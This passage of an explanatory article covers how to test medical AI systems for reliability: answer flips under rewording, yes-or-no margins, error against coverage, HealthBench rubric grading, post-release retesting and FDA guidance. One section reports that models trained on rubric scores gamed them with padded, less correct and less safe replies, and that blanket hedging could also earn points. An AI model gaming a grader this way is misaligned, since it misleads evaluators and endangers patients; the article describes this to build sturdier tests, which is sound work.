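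Some of that fall would occur even if wording had no effect. A model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, also reports that some variants within a family of prompts change the objects or the layout, not just the wording. The result is therefore good evidence that a single-try score overstates reliability, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to rewording.

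The exam isn't medical. The failure rate would also be lower across all easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. The most relevant detail for medical imaging is that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

### Distance from the decision boundary

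A flip rate records whether an answer changed, but not how close it came to changing. For yes-or-no questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan measure this with the margin

$$m = \ln p(\text{yes}) - \ln p(\text{no})$$

The model answers yes if the margin m is above zero, the decision boundary, and no if it is below. In one example, MedGemma-4B had a margin of 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?" If yes and no are the only options, the probability of yes is more than 99.9% for the first question and about 35% for the second.

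Large shifts can occur without a flip, and small ones can cause it:

| Margins for two wordings | Probability of yes | Shift | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 and 0.5 | 98% and 62% | 3.5 | No |
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 55% and 45% | 0.4 | Yes |

The wording has a much larger effect in the first row, and another rewording might well flip that answer. In the second row, the model is close to undecided whichever wording is used. A plain answer would be risky in both cases, but a flip rate identifies only the second.

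Margins can also distinguish between models whose answers no longer flip. Sadanandan and Behzadan made three versions of MedGemma by adding trained weights to its early, middle or late layers. None of the three flipped an answer on 355 validation questions, but the average shift in margin was still 0.26 for the early-layer version, 0.38 for the middle and 0.70 for the late, compared with 1.87 before training.

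A small shift isn't always good. A model that always answers yes can have almost no shift, and one whose margins all shrink towards zero will have smaller shifts even if its answers flip as often as before. The measure also requires one-word answers and access to the model's probabilities, so it can't be used to assess the free-text advice a patient would read.

### Error against coverage

If a system withholds some answers, its accuracy on the rest means little without its coverage, the share of questions it answers. A tester can rank the answers by confidence and calculate what the error rate would be if the system gave only the top 20%, the top 40% and so on. On a plot of error against coverage, the error rate falls as coverage falls if the system's confidence is informative, and stays flat if it isn't.

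This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each answers 100 yes-or-no questions in four wordings. Model A gets 80 right and 20 wrong in every wording. Model B gets 60 right in every wording. It gets each of the other 40 right in two wordings and wrong in two, and it gets 20 of those 40 right in the original wording.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 80% | 80% |
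| Questions with a flip | 0% | 40% |
| Questions right in every wording | 80% | 60% |
| Coverage if the system withholds unstable answers | 100% | 60% |
| Wrong answers given by that system | 20 | 0 |

Model A scores better on flips and on the worst wording. Without a check, both models would give 20 wrong answers, but a system that checks other wordings before replying can catch all of model B's errors and none of model A's. With the check and the earlier penalties of 20 for a wrong answer and 1 for a withheld one, model A would score 400 and model B 40, where lower is better. If withholding an answer were more than half as harmful as giving a wrong one, model A would be the better choice. Real models make some errors that the check catches and some that it misses, so the gap would be smaller.

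A fair comparison uses the same coverage for both models. If model A withheld 40 answers at random, its error rate would still be 20%, compared with zero for model B. The questions should also be of the same type, because a system can lower its error rate just by declining a difficult type. Testers should plot dangerous errors separately, because the curve gives a missed haemorrhage the same weight as a wrong name for the angle of an X-ray.

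The developer should choose the confidence threshold on one set of questions and measure the error on another. A threshold chosen to give 5% error on one set will usually give a higher error rate on new questions.

### Grading free-text replies

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests replies closer to those users see. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 medical conversations, and GPT-4.1 grades the replies. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) quotes two of the doctors' criteria. Stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections earns 7 points, and recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one loses 8.

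The score, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of points for all criteria met, including negative ones}}{\text{sum of all positive points available}}$$

Suppose a conversation has two positive criteria, worth 7 and 5 points, and a criterion worth −8 points for dangerous advice. A reply that meets both positive criteria scores 12/12, or 100%. If it also includes the dangerous advice, it scores 4/12, or 33%. Good content can therefore partly offset a dangerous error, so a test of emergency advice should fail such a reply outright.

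Two of HealthBench's themes match columns of the outcome table: responding under uncertainty, and handling incomplete questions, for which the model should ask for details. Grading these replies is difficult even for doctors. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements of whether a reply met a criterion. Doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall, 19.2% of those about hedging and 30.0% of those about seeking context.

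Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation raised the odds of disagreement among graders about 2.5 times, while uncertainty in the medical evidence had no detectable effect. A tester could help graders by showing them the complete case and specifying which missing fact the system should have requested, but most of the disagreement would probably remain, because missing information explained only about 3% of its variation. A difference of two or three points between systems on this theme may be due more to the graders than to the systems.

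Rubrics can also reward replies that try to cover everything. About three-quarters of HealthBench's criteria concern content a reply should include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, models trained on rubric scores gave more complete replies but did worse than the original model on correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. A system could also earn points by hedging every answer, so the test needs questions with stable answers, on which hedging loses points.

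HealthBench also measures how bad a model's worst reply is. TechRound reports that when models answered the same question 16 times, the worst score could be a third below the average. Because the wording stays the same, this test measures only sampling noise. To test the effect of rewording, a developer could collect 16 replies across four wordings of the question and compare their lowest score with the lowest score from 16 replies to the original wording.

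OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, a successor for clinicians' work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access. This is impressive evidence of ability, but an average score doesn't show how the model replies when its answer depends on how the question is worded.

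### Testing after release

After a hospital approves a system, the supplier may update the model, or the developer may edit the instructions, the search library or the program that writes rewordings. Any of these changes can make stable questions unstable, so each should trigger a repeat of the test, including the labelling of unstable questions.

An update, like a rewording, can change many answers without changing the total score, so the tester should compare results from before and after the update question by question. A clinician should read the new failures before the update reaches users, because in one of them the model could be telling someone with a possible haemorrhage to rest.

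The size of the test limits what it can detect. If the answer flips on 10% of 500 questions, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way. Detecting rare failures takes more questions. Even if a system handles 300 emergency questions without a mistake, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. Developers should also keep most of the questions private so that later models can't learn the answers. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their exam.

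Logs from real use can include wordings that a model is unlikely to write. For each question, the system can record the user's words, its own rewordings, the answers to each, its final reply, and the versions of the model and instructions. Questions that users rephrase after an unhelpful reply are especially useful, but they count as rewordings only if they add no new facts. Because health questions are private, the developer needs permission to keep them and should remove anything that identifies the patient.

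A review that covers only disagreements will miss errors that stay the same when the question is rephrased. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the answers that passed the check and, where possible, compare them with later evidence, such as a radiologist's report. This also shows whether answers with a given level of agreement are still right as often as the system assumes.

### What regulators ask about repeatability

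The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on AI medical software recommends measuring both repeatability and reproducibility, as Shyr and colleagues reported in November 2025. A reproducibility test can vary the wording of questions, but it can instead vary only the user or the experimental set-up. A developer could therefore report good reproducibility without rewording any questions, so a hospital should ask which conditions the developer varied.

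Shyr and colleagues say that medical journals have also called for studies of AI to assess variability. A published flip rate is useful only if researchers also report how many rewordings they used, how they checked them, what the denominator was, which model version and settings they tested, and how they treated hedges and refusals.

Shyr and colleagues found that neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy, so good scores on these measures don't show that a system is accurate. Llama 3.2-1B, a small model included as a cheap alternative to ChatGPT-4, gave the answers that stayed closest in meaning across different instructions for reasoning about a case.
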